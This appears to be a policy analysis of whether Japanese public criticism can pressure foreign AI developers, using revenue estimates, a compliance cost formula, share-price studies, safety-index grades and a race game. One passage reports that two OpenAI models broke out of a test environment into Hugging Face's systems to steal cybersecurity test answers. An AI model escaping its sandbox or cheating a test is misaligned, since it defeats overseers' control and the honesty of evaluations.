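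Other Japanese developers are concentrating on narrower products. Sakana AI, which is not among the five, has built a system with MUFG Bank that analyses loan applications and drafts the approval documents. Specialised products like this can reduce a bank's need for a foreign chatbot, but a ministry could not give one to 180,000 staff in place of Claude.

Japanese models do not entirely remove foreign dependence, either. In 2024, the first round of the economy ministry's support programme for model developers paid for computing time on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Later rounds let developers choose any provider, and Sakura now offers a domestic option. But a serious dispute with Washington could still disrupt Japanese developers' supply of chips.

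If the government stopped using a foreign supplier now, domestic models could cover translation between Japanese and English and perhaps some routine office work. Google's or OpenAI's models would be a more realistic replacement for the rest. If Japanese models improve enough to take over more of this work, the government will then have to convince Washington that its warnings about foreign models are not protectionism, since it buys and subsidises domestic ones. It will need to publish results from tests that apply the same standard to both.

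## What a public naming would cost a developer in Japan

A developer that receives guidance from the Japanese government can comply, or it can refuse and risk a public warning. If the company cares only about its own finances, it should comply when

q × (J + W + E) > B

The letters stand for the following:

- q is the chance that the government names the company if it refuses.
- J is what the company would then lose in Japan.
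- W is what it would lose in the rest of the world.
- E is the expected cost of later legal measures, such as orders or fines.
- B is what compliance would cost, including any ground the company loses to rivals.

The amounts should all cover the same period, because a company may pay for a filter once but lose a customer's revenue for years. Under the current Act, E is close to zero, though a company might worry that a scandal would lead to a tougher law.

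The formula treats compliance as all or nothing, but a company can offer officials a cheaper change and hope they accept it. The formula also leaves out precedent. A developer that agrees to a request from Japan may expect similar requests from other governments, which makes compliance cost more than the change itself.

The formula's largest omission is probably what managers believe. Managers who already agree with the advice may follow it even if they see no chance of a public warning. Some have a legal basis for doing so. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated public purpose. A company owned by its founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so disappointed investors could not easily force a change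 of course. Anthropic's managers can therefore follow advice even when the formula implies that doing so costs too much, and refuse Japanese advice they think is wrong even when refusing is expensive.

### Japan's share of users and revenue

Japan probably supplies a few per cent of the leading developers' AI sales, though the evidence is indirect.

For OpenAI, the best starting point is the number of users in Japan. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* lists Japan among ChatGPT's largest markets, with the United States, India, Brazil and France. Microsoft estimates that 22.5% of people in Japan used generative AI in early 2026, or about 28 million of the country's 123 million people. If all of them used ChatGPT every week, they would make up about 3% of its 900 million weekly users, which is a rough ceiling on Japan's share. The ceiling rises to just under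 4% if it is based instead on the 26.7% of people who had ever used generative AI in a 2024 government survey cited by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府).

A country's share of OpenAI's revenue can differ from its share of users. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay for a subscription, and a user's value to advertisers depends heavily on where they live. Pinterest, for example, earns an average of $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere, according to The Decoder. OpenAI probably earns less from a user in Japan than from one in the United States, but more than from one in India, where it offers a plan at around $5 a month. Japan's share of revenue may therefore be somewhat higher than its share of users, but a figure above 10% would be surprising.

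About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Japan's share must be well below that, because that third also includes Europe, India, South Korea and every other foreign market. If Japan supplied an eighth of that foreign revenue, it would account for about 4% of the total.

Japan looks more important in figures for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic (2026) listed Japan third in overall use, after the United States and India. In an earlier Anthropic ranking, the United States had 21.6% of use, and Brazil, Japan and South Korea had similar shares behind India. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from outside the chatbot. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, metered use, mainly by businesses and software developers, supplied 79% of revenue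 in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions supplied the other 21%. A country can therefore rank high in chatbot use and still contribute little revenue.

Google's exposure is the hardest to estimate. Its parent company, Alphabet, groups Japan with the rest of Asia and the Pacific in its accounts, and most of its revenue comes from advertising rather than AI models. Google also builds its Gemini models into its search engine, office software, browser and phones. Anyone in Japan who wanted to avoid Gemini entirely might have to replace several products, and few people would. But Google also has a large business in Japan outside AI, and a bad enough dispute over Gemini could damage that business too.

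### How Japanese customers might react

The government has not yet formally named an AI developer, so nobody has seen how Japanese customers would respond. The best available evidence is about who the customers are and how easily they can leave.

Large businesses matter most to Anthropic. According to Sacra, it earned 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026 from more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000, and the rest from about 40 million smaller customers. Lawyers and security staff at large companies can block a supplier, and an official warning would give them a reason to do so. A bank that kept using a chatbot after a minister had called it unsafe would have trouble defending that choice if something went wrong. This effect may be stronger in Japan if the government's advisers were right that Japanese companies are unusually careful about the law.

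A warning could also keep a developer from winning new contracts. In the 2024 survey, 55.2% of Japanese companies used generative AI at work, compared with 90.6% in the United States, so many Japanese firms had yet to choose a supplier. A company still comparing chatbots can drop one at almost no cost.

Existing customers can often switch as well. BTW Media's *OpenAI opens its first Asian office in Tokyo for Japanese business* lists Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, as an OpenAI customer, and Anthropic's *Opening our Tokyo office* lists it as a user of Claude for programming. Sacra notes that companies often use both suppliers and move work between them when new models come out. It also reports that Spellbook, a legal software company, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began to compete with it. A grievance can therefore lead a business customer to move its spending,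 but competition from a supplier is a stronger grievance than a critical statement from Tokyo.

Resellers make switching even easier. Partners such as Amazon and Google handled about 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025. A Japanese company that buys Claude through Amazon can switch to another model without changing its cloud provider.

However, business customers will probably care only if the warning concerns something they use. Nomura Research Institute uses Claude to analyse documents. If officials warned that Claude exposed confidential files, the institute would have a reason to stop using it. If they warned that a developer's image generator produced sexual pictures of real people, the institute might disapprove but carry on. Customers also have little reason to switch if every leading developer does the same thing. A company would lose few sales over a warning about training on pirated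 books if its customers believed that its rivals had done it too.

Consumers are probably less responsive than businesses. In the 2024 survey, about 40% of Japanese people who did not use generative AI said they had no need for it, and 39% said they did not know how to use it. Fewer than 4% mentioned worries about leaks, security or safety, even though the public widely supports regulating AI. People may want the government to control a risk without letting it affect which apps they use. However, these answers may not show how existing users would react to a warning, because they come from non-users.

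OpenAI also loses little money when someone on a free plan leaves, but this is changing. ChatGPT now shows ads in Japan to people on the free and Go plans, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads go live in Japan and South Korea*. Advertisers can pause a campaign within hours and tend to avoid products in the middle of a scandal. This makes OpenAI's ad income in Japan unusually sensitive to bad publicity, although that income is new and probably still small.

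### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any one company. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of 100, of which Japan supplies 4. If the government names it, the developer loses 5% of its Japanese sales, which is 0.2, and 0.5% of its sales elsewhere, which is 0.48. No legal measures follow. The company thinks there is a 25% chance that the government will name it, so the expected loss from refusing is

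0.25 × (0.2 + 0.48 + 0) = 0.17

A filter that costs 0.1 is worth adding, but delaying a new model at a cost of 2 is not worthwhile. Even if the company were certain that the government would name it, it would lose only 0.68 by being named.

Anthropic took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. For a company of that size, the expected loss would be about $115 million a year, the filter would cost $68 million and the delay $1.4 billion. Many filters would cost much less than $68 million, so the case for small product changes is probably stronger than the example suggests. The full loss after a naming would be about $460 million a year. Anthropic estimated that price cuts alone reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet its total sales rose by 47%.

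The result depends much more on some assumptions than on others:

| Assumption | Loss if named | Expected loss | Add the filter (cost 0.1)? | Delay the model (cost 2)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 0.68 | 0.17 | Yes | No |
| Chance of naming is 2% | 0.68 | 0.01 | No | No |
| Naming is certain | 0.68 | 0.68 | Yes | No |
| Japan supplies 8 of the 100 | 0.86 | 0.22 | Yes | No |
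| Japanese sales fall by 20% | 1.28 | 0.32 | Yes | No |
| No losses outside Japan | 0.20 | 0.05 | No | No |
| Sales outside Japan fall by 2% | 2.12 | 0.53 | Yes | No |

The decision whether to add the filter depends most on the chance of being named. The company should add it if that chance is above about 15% and refuse if it is lower. Losses abroad matter next most, making up 70% of the total even though the example assumes that customers elsewhere react only a tenth as strongly as those in Japan. Doubling Japan's share of revenue raises the expected loss by only about a quarter.

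The cost of complying with the delay outweighs everything else. If naming were certain and foreign losses stayed the same, the company would have to lose 38% of its Japanese sales before a delay made financial sense. If the chance of naming were 25%, even losing every customer in Japan would not be enough to justify the delay financially. The assumed delay cost of 2 is not extreme, since it equals about one week's revenue. In Mowshowitz's reading (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), Anthropic will not slow down unless its rivals do too.

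Compliance can be expensive even when it causes no delay. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Japanese advice to enforce its own rules led the company to cut off all of these customers worldwide, it would lose more than the entire Japanese market is worth in the example.

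The example also counts sales rather than profit, which can overstate the loss. Anthropic rented $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity in the third quarter. A company that short of computers can sell a lost customer's share to someone else and recover much of the money. If demand weakened, the loss would be greater, because the company has already promised to pay for its computers whether or not customers use them. A year's lost sales may also understate the damage, because Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and a customer who leaves now might have bought much more later.

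### Whether Japan is too small to matter

A 4% share of sales is small but still worth a lot of money. OpenAI was on course for more than $40 billion in annualised revenue, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), and 4% of $40 billion is $1.6 billion. The same share of Anthropic's sales would be about $2.7 billion, although the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Neither company would give up that much business lightly. But a public naming would put only part of it at risk, and the people deciding whether to delay a model would weigh that part against worldwide sales.

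Growth in Japan gives the country more influence over a developer only if sales there grow faster than sales elsewhere, and the figures here do not show that. Microsoft ranked Japan third in the world for growth in the use of generative AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the Asia-Pacific region grew more than tenfold in the year before it opened its Tokyo office, but its total revenue grew at a similar pace, rising nearly twelvefold from $386 million in 2024 to $4.585 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The example also suggests that a larger share of sales would add less influence than one might expect.

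OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Tokyo. These offices matter more for the access they give Japan than for money, because their cost is trivial for companies of this size. Local staff can explain to headquarters why a letter from a ministry matters, and they have to face Japanese customers if the company ignores it. They probably help with requests that headquarters could easily meet but would otherwise overlook, but they are much less able to stop a worldwide release.

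SoftBank is OpenAI's partner in Japan and one of its largest shareholders, so it loses money if OpenAI falls behind its rivals. That stake alone gives SoftBank much the same incentives as OpenAI, including a reason to resist a costly delay. But SoftBank also runs a mobile network in Japan and depends on the goodwill of Japanese regulators and customers, so a quarrel between OpenAI and the government could hurt it in ways that would not appear in OpenAI's accounts. SoftBank therefore has a reason to press OpenAI for concessions, most likely ones that would calm the dispute without reducing the value of its shares.

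Investors could briefly matter to Anthropic. In November 2026 it was planning to raise $3 billion to $3.5 billion from the Japanese public in its IPO. It told Japan's finance ministry that it would offer 38.5 million to 50 million shares at an indicative $70 to $78 each, according to 金融界's *万亿美元IPO融资版图剑指全球！Anthropic(ANT.US)拟在日募资最高35亿美元* (2026). Raising $3.5 billion would set a record for a foreign company in Japan, according to 이's *앤트로픽, 美IPO로 日서만 4조7천억원 조달…해외기업 역대 최대* (2026).

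If a warning came during such a sale, the company might have to explain the dispute to investors and could sell fewer shares or accept a lower price. A warning would have much less influence after the sale, because the company would already have the money. Japanese shareholders could still sell their shares, but they could not force managers to follow official advice, because the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so even the full Japanese amount would add less than 3%.

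Japan's content industry is probably the best reply to the argument from size, at least for some products. People worldwide ask image and video generators for characters from Japanese anime, manga and games. The owners of those characters can sue developers or refuse to license their work, however few Japanese people subscribe to a chatbot. A government statement that a service copies protected characters would support the owners' complaints and might make other rights holders less willing to sign a deal. Japan's copyright law also lets developers train models on published works without permission in many cases, so they have a reason to avoid a scandal that would strengthen calls to narrow that exception.

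This pressure applies mainly to companies that make images and video. It would have little effect on a developer that earns most of its money from programming and office work. The pressure also concerns what models copy, not whether they are safe to release.

### The threat to leave Japan

A developer could answer official pressure by threatening to withdraw from Japan. Under the current Act, carrying out that threat would make little financial sense, because the company can reject the advice and keep selling. In the worked example, a company that refuses, stays and is publicly named loses 0.68, while one that leaves loses all 4 from Japan. Leaving would also give its rivals a rich market in which many businesses have yet to choose a supplier, and it would disrupt customers based elsewhere that use its models in their Japanese offices.

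A threat to leave Japan would be more credible against a law with large penalties. Leaving could become the cheaper choice if staying meant paying more in penalties than the market was worth or changing a model worldwide. Even then, a company would probably try smaller steps first, such as removing one feature, delaying a new model's Japanese launch, or stopping sales to consumers while keeping its business customers. These steps cost less than full withdrawal, so officials have more reason to believe a company would take them.

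Partial withdrawal might be what the government wanted. If officials object to an image generator and the company switches it off in Japan, most of the local harm from it stops. Withdrawal does not work for a model that helps people plan cyberattacks, because someone abroad could still use it against a Japanese hospital, while Japanese companies would lose a tool that might have helped them defend themselves. For dangers that cross borders, Japan needs the developer to change the model everywhere, and a withdrawal would leave officials with even less influence over the developer.

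A threat to leave might still work if officials believed it. Ministers want wider use of AI, so even a small chance of losing a leading service could make them hesitate to publish a warning. In the formula, the threat would lower q, the chance of naming, without changing the company's loss from a warning. Officials have good reason to resist such a threat, because ministries could replace any one of their foreign suppliers, and a developer that left over a warning would lose far more than it was likely to lose from the warning.

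## How criticism from Japan could reach audiences abroad

Japan accounts for only a few per cent of the leading developers' AI sales, so the best case for reputational enforcement depends on amplification, the spread of one government's criticism to customers, investors, staff and regulators in other countries. A Japanese finding against OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would probably be reported worldwide within a day, because journalists everywhere cover these companies. Foreign readers could not easily dismiss it as hostility to technology, because Japan's government wants the country to be the world's most "AI-friendly". The companies also sell much the same models everywhere, so a fault found by Japanese officials probably exists in other countries too.

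The losses could be large. In the worked example of a company with sales of 100, customers abroad already caused most of the damage. If they reacted half as strongly as customers in Japan, the company would lose 2.4 abroad. A company certain to be named would then have a financial reason to accept even the model delay that cost 2.

But people abroad have to hear about the finding, care about it and have some way to act on it.

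### Customers and investors

Suppose a German manufacturer uses a chatbot that the Japanese government has criticised. Its managers would have to work out whether the criticism applied to their version and whether the fault was bad enough to justify changing supplier. A published test that their own security staff could repeat would be much more useful to them than a statement that the developer had been uncooperative, from which they would learn almost nothing about the product.

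Some buyers already see safety ratings presented as purchasing information. After a non-profit gave AI developers poor grades in July 2026, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told its business readers that the grades raised questions about "vendor governance". It also noted that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model works in practice.

Investors mainly need to know whether official criticism will reduce a company's future profits. If the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, as those of Google's parent Alphabet do, investors can sell within minutes. Share prices are therefore the best measure of what such criticism costs a firm, although the studies of this effect cover other industries.

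### What official findings do to share prices

The most useful study is *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017), which examines penalties that the UK's Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange announced between January 2001 and January 2011. The regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, and private lawsuits rarely followed, so investors learned about the misconduct, the fine and any compensation all at once from a single statement.

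Armour and colleagues began with 341 cases and kept the 83 that involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then removed cases in which news had leaked, the compensation was unspecified, the company had changed owners or other company news came out at the same time. For each of the remaining 40, they used about a year of earlier trading to estimate how the share price normally moved with the market. They measured how far the price departed from that pattern between the day before the announcement and the day after, then subtracted the fine and compensation. They treated the rest as the reputational loss. Amounts below are percentages of the company's market value.

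| Who was harmed | Cases | Change in share price | Fine and compensation | Change beyond those payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone in the sample | 40 | −1.68% | 0.27% | −1.41% |
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | −2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | +0.43% |

In the whole sample, the reputational loss was about nine times the average fine, or five times fines and compensation together. But all of it came from cases that harmed customers or investors, such as selling people unsuitable financial products. In cases that harmed third parties who did not trade with the firm, such as weak checks on money laundering and attempts to manipulate the market, the price change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average fine was higher in these third-party cases, so small fines do not explain the difference.

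Fourteen cases is a small sample, and the figures are compatible with an average fall of about 2% even in those cases. However, research on pollution, which also mostly harms outsiders, has produced similar results. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental law lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. According to Mirova's summary, they studied 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured share prices over two days around the first press report, and had documented fines for 148 of the cases. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. With newer data, they found smaller price falls and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average.

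The British percentages cannot be applied directly to AI companies, because Armour and colleagues found that larger firms lost a smaller share of their value. A loss of 2.31% would be $23 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, far more than a leading developer is likely to earn from AI in Japan in a year. But a company that size is roughly 40 times as large as the median firm in the sample, and the estimated size effect, taken literally, would reduce its loss by about 1.5 percentage points, to about $8 billion. This adjustment is very uncertain, since the size effect disappears in some of the paper's checks and no firm in the sample was worth more than £108 billion.

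The British regulators also gave firms a chance to reply and reached a formal decision before publishing anything. Article 16 has no such procedure, so investors would have less reason to treat a Japanese warning as proven.

### AI risks that fall on outsiders

Some AI harms clearly affect customers, such as a chatbot exposing a client's confidential files or giving a user dangerous medical advice. Based on the British evidence, a Japanese finding about such faults could be expensive for the developer abroad.

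Many of the harms that worry governments most fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. For example, a stranger turns a woman's photograph into a sexual image, a video generator copies an artist's characters, or a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital. Losing control of a very powerful model would harm everyone, including the developer's customers, who could not avoid the danger just by switching supplier. The share-price studies suggest that publicity alone costs companies little when the victims are outsiders. A VoxEU column on the British results concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties in such cases. This is a problem for Japan because its current Act has no penalties.

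The comparison with finance may be too pessimistic, though, because harm to an outsider can reveal a fault that also threatens customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Any business that let similar models work on its computers had reason to worry too. Depositors learn much less about the safety of their savings from a bank's weak money-laundering checks.

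Japanese officials would therefore get more attention abroad if they could explain what a harm to outsiders means for the model's paying customers. This would be fairly easy for an agent that ignores restrictions, but much harder for a generator of fake sexual images, which most business customers never use.

### Employees

The share-price studies do not measure how a company's staff react, and staff may care more about outsiders than investors do. They can object internally, talk to journalists, refuse to work on a project or leave for a competitor. A Japanese finding would lead them to do so only if they believed it and blamed their employer. Staff usually know more about the models than officials in Tokyo do, so they would more often use a finding to make a case to managers than learn something new from it.

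The largest public action by AI staff so far is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask any company to slow down now. A copy of the list from that evening (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,300 within a week.

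Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reproduces a rough count by company, which uses LinkedIn for the number of employees:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and Nolan connects the two. This is some evidence that a publicised harm to another company can prompt staff across the industry to act, including senior staff such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who both signed.

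The letter is weaker evidence that staff will push an employer to do something the employer dislikes. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing, so staff pressure may be weakest at the companies where outsiders most want it.

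Another open letter is a better test of employees' independence. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of their AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had publicly designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not allow its technology to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but staff at these rival companies took Anthropic's side. Japan could expect help from employees only when they thought its criticism was right.

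Publicity has had a clearer effect on how companies treat staff who speak out. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after the media revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). None of the other companies the institute assessed had published theirs.

### Foreign regulators

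Regulators matter most for harms to outsiders, because they can make a company pay for damage that its customers and investors would ignore. European officials could use a Japanese finding to decide which model to test and what to ask. To prove that the developer had broken European law, they would still have to show that the same conduct broke their own rules, using evidence that would stand up in their own procedures.

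The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026. If a warning from Tokyo raised the chance of that fine by 10 percentage points, it would add about $200 million to the company's expected losses. In the worked example, the expected loss from refusing Japanese advice was only $115 million at that scale. Civil penalties under American state laws are far smaller and would hardly affect the calculation.

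Publicised incidents influence legislators. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer cited such break-ins and the employees' letter in a call for "clear, mandatory rules" (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*, 2026). In September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws described the incidents as a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Neither statement imposed consequences on a developer, however, and the legislators were reacting to attacks that American companies had disclosed themselves, not to a foreign government's report.

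Japan has not yet formally named a developer, so no foreign regulator has had the chance to respond. Even if Japan did so, the effect would be hard to isolate when many governments object to the same product at once, as they did with xAI's Grok.

### How Google responded to criticism of a late safety report

Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably the closest thing to a test of whether publicity works without penalties. The company had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports on major new models. It made similar promises under the G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Japan had led the work on the G7 code, so it had as good a reason to complain as any country.

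Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. On 2 April it told Fortune that one was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published the card, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company appeared to have broken all three pledges. Google also would not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

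About three weeks after the release, Google published a six-page card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, criticised it for leaving out important test results. He told Fortune that Google might not have finished testing, or might have decided to withhold the results until the model was no longer a "preview". A longer report followed in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They asked the company to publish reports on a fixed timetable, count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and name the outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, but it also confirmed that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which it had declined to confirm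 in April.

Google documented its next major release more promptly. It released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* page, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the same date for the model's card. That month the company also published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In March it had released a "preview" with no card, so this was a change in conduct and close to what the lawmakers had asked for.

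The criticism may not have caused the improvement. The EU's documentation duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, between the two releases, and Google had already promised a fuller report when the lawmakers wrote. The improvement was also uneven. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026, Google ran its tests for severe risks but gave only a short summary of the results, according to the review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

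At most, publicity made Google publish documents sooner. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed on the market while the public waited for its safety report, and there is no evidence that publicity delayed a later model. Publishing a report on time is one of the easiest changes a developer can make.

### Audits of the White House commitments

Outsiders have also tried to create pressure by scoring many companies against the same standard. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored Google and 15 other companies on eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using only what the company had made public by the end of 2024.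 They agreed 76% of the time and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement that met the standard for sharing information with the government.

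A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with that score might have good security that it has not disclosed. The researchers also assessed the companies at a single point in time, so the audit cannot show whether the commitments changed anything or whether the companies improved after seeing their scores.

Still, the result is discouraging for Japan's voluntary guidelines. These companies made their promises publicly to the government of their largest market, and many left little evidence that they kept them. Wang and colleagues blame this partly on vague wording and the lack of any system to monitor progress. Japan could fix both without new penalties, for instance by asking each developer to report after six months on what it had done.

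### Repeated safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has graded developers several times, so its index is more useful than a single audit for judging whether exposure changes their conduct. In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and an optional company survey. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) openly aims at "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

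The grades use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives the earlier scores:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
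| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |

Alibaba Cloud received a D− in both later editions, and Mistral received an F in the first edition that included it. In the original 2024 index, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies received a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

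Most companies' scores rose slightly in the year to July 2026, while xAI's fell by almost half. The institute changed the indicators between editions, so small differences mean little. New laws and more capable models could also have raised or lowered the scores.

Participation is a more direct sign of influence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown almost no interest at first, but that the survey was now affecting their internal discussions (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Five companies took part in the December 2025 edition (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025), and five in July 2026. So the index persuaded some companies to disclose more, but participation then stopped growing. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the latest survey.

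The leading companies do best on sharing information, where the top three received a B+ and two B−s. None scored above a D+ on preparing for catastrophic loss of control. The reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. If repeated bad grades could make companies keep promises that are expensive to keep, these four should have been among the most likely to do so, since they had the highest scores and all answered the survey.

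The institute's views affect how much weight its grades deserve. Several of its reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. An official Japanese test might persuade sceptical customers more easily, provided it measured a model's behaviour rather than the company's statements about it.

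### Why criticism from Tokyo might not spread

New stories about AI companies quickly displace older ones. This does not always undo the financial damage, since the British firms that had harmed customers or investors did not recover their share-price losses within ten days. But a slow investigation may criticise a product that the developer has already withdrawn. Google, for example, withdrew the preview of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, about four months after releasing it.

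The constant criticism that AI developers already face is a bigger problem for Japan. Customers who already know about lawsuits, break-ins and failing grades will not change their opinion much when one more government complains. Armour and colleagues suggest that large firms lose proportionally less for a similar reason, because investors already know more about them and an announcement adds less. Repeating foreign complaints would probably achieve little, so Japan would have to publish new facts, such as results from AISI's own tests.

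Some developers might benefit from an official warning, because a company that advertises a chatbot with few restrictions can present the warning as proof that it refuses to censor its users. In the worked example, a 0.2% gain in foreign sales would cancel the entire loss in Japan. Warnings seem more likely to attract consumers than businesses, so the risk of helping the developer is greatest with products like image generators and smallest with tools sold to banks. It is unclear how many users developers have gained by defying governments.

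Language is the easiest obstacle to remove. A foreign newspaper may translate a minister's most striking sentence but leave out the supporting test, which buyers and regulators need. The Cabinet Office could publish an English version of its criticism on the same day, specifying the exact model tested, the questions officials asked and the answers they received. It would also have to name the product. It named no company in its 2025 surveys of deepfakes and hiring software, so translating them would not have told foreign customers which companies to avoid.

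## Whether competition between developers outweighs reputation

A developer that delays a model to satisfy the Japanese government loses a few weeks' sales and gives its rivals time to win over its customers and build their own next models. Race pressure is a developer's incentive to avoid delays and restrictions because its rivals would gain from them. In the formula for a company's choice, this pressure was part of B, the cost of complying, and the rivals' conduct was fixed. But each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

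### A race between two firms

Suppose firms A and B are each about to train a more powerful model. Each can hold back for a few months to improve its safeguards, or it can race. The payoffs below are invented and, as in the earlier worked example, use units in which a company's annual revenue is 100. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and each firm's payoff is set to zero if both race.

| | B holds back | B races |
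| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| A races | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

If only one firm races, it gains 3 by reaching customers first, and the other loses 2. If both hold back, each gains 1, because neither falls behind and both run less risk of an expensive accident. If both race, each gets 0, so both prefer mutual restraint to a race. But A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 1 if B holds back, and 0 instead of −2 if B races. B has the same incentives, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

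Now suppose that a firm that races also loses r in reputation. Racing is worth 2 more than holding back whether or not the other firm races, so r changes the outcome only if it exceeds 2. In the worked example, the company loses 0.68 if it is publicly named. The chance of that is 25%, so the expected loss is 0.17. If r is 0.17, both firms still race, and each ends up with −0.17 instead of 0.

Reputation restrains firms better if they fear falling behind more than they want to get ahead. Suppose that a firm loses 4 instead of 2 by holding back while its rival races, and loses 3 in reputation by racing. Each firm's best choice is then to copy the other. Either mutual restraint or a race can last, depending on what each firm believes its rival will do. In this case, a government needs to reassure each firm that the other will hold back, as well as threaten both with bad publicity.

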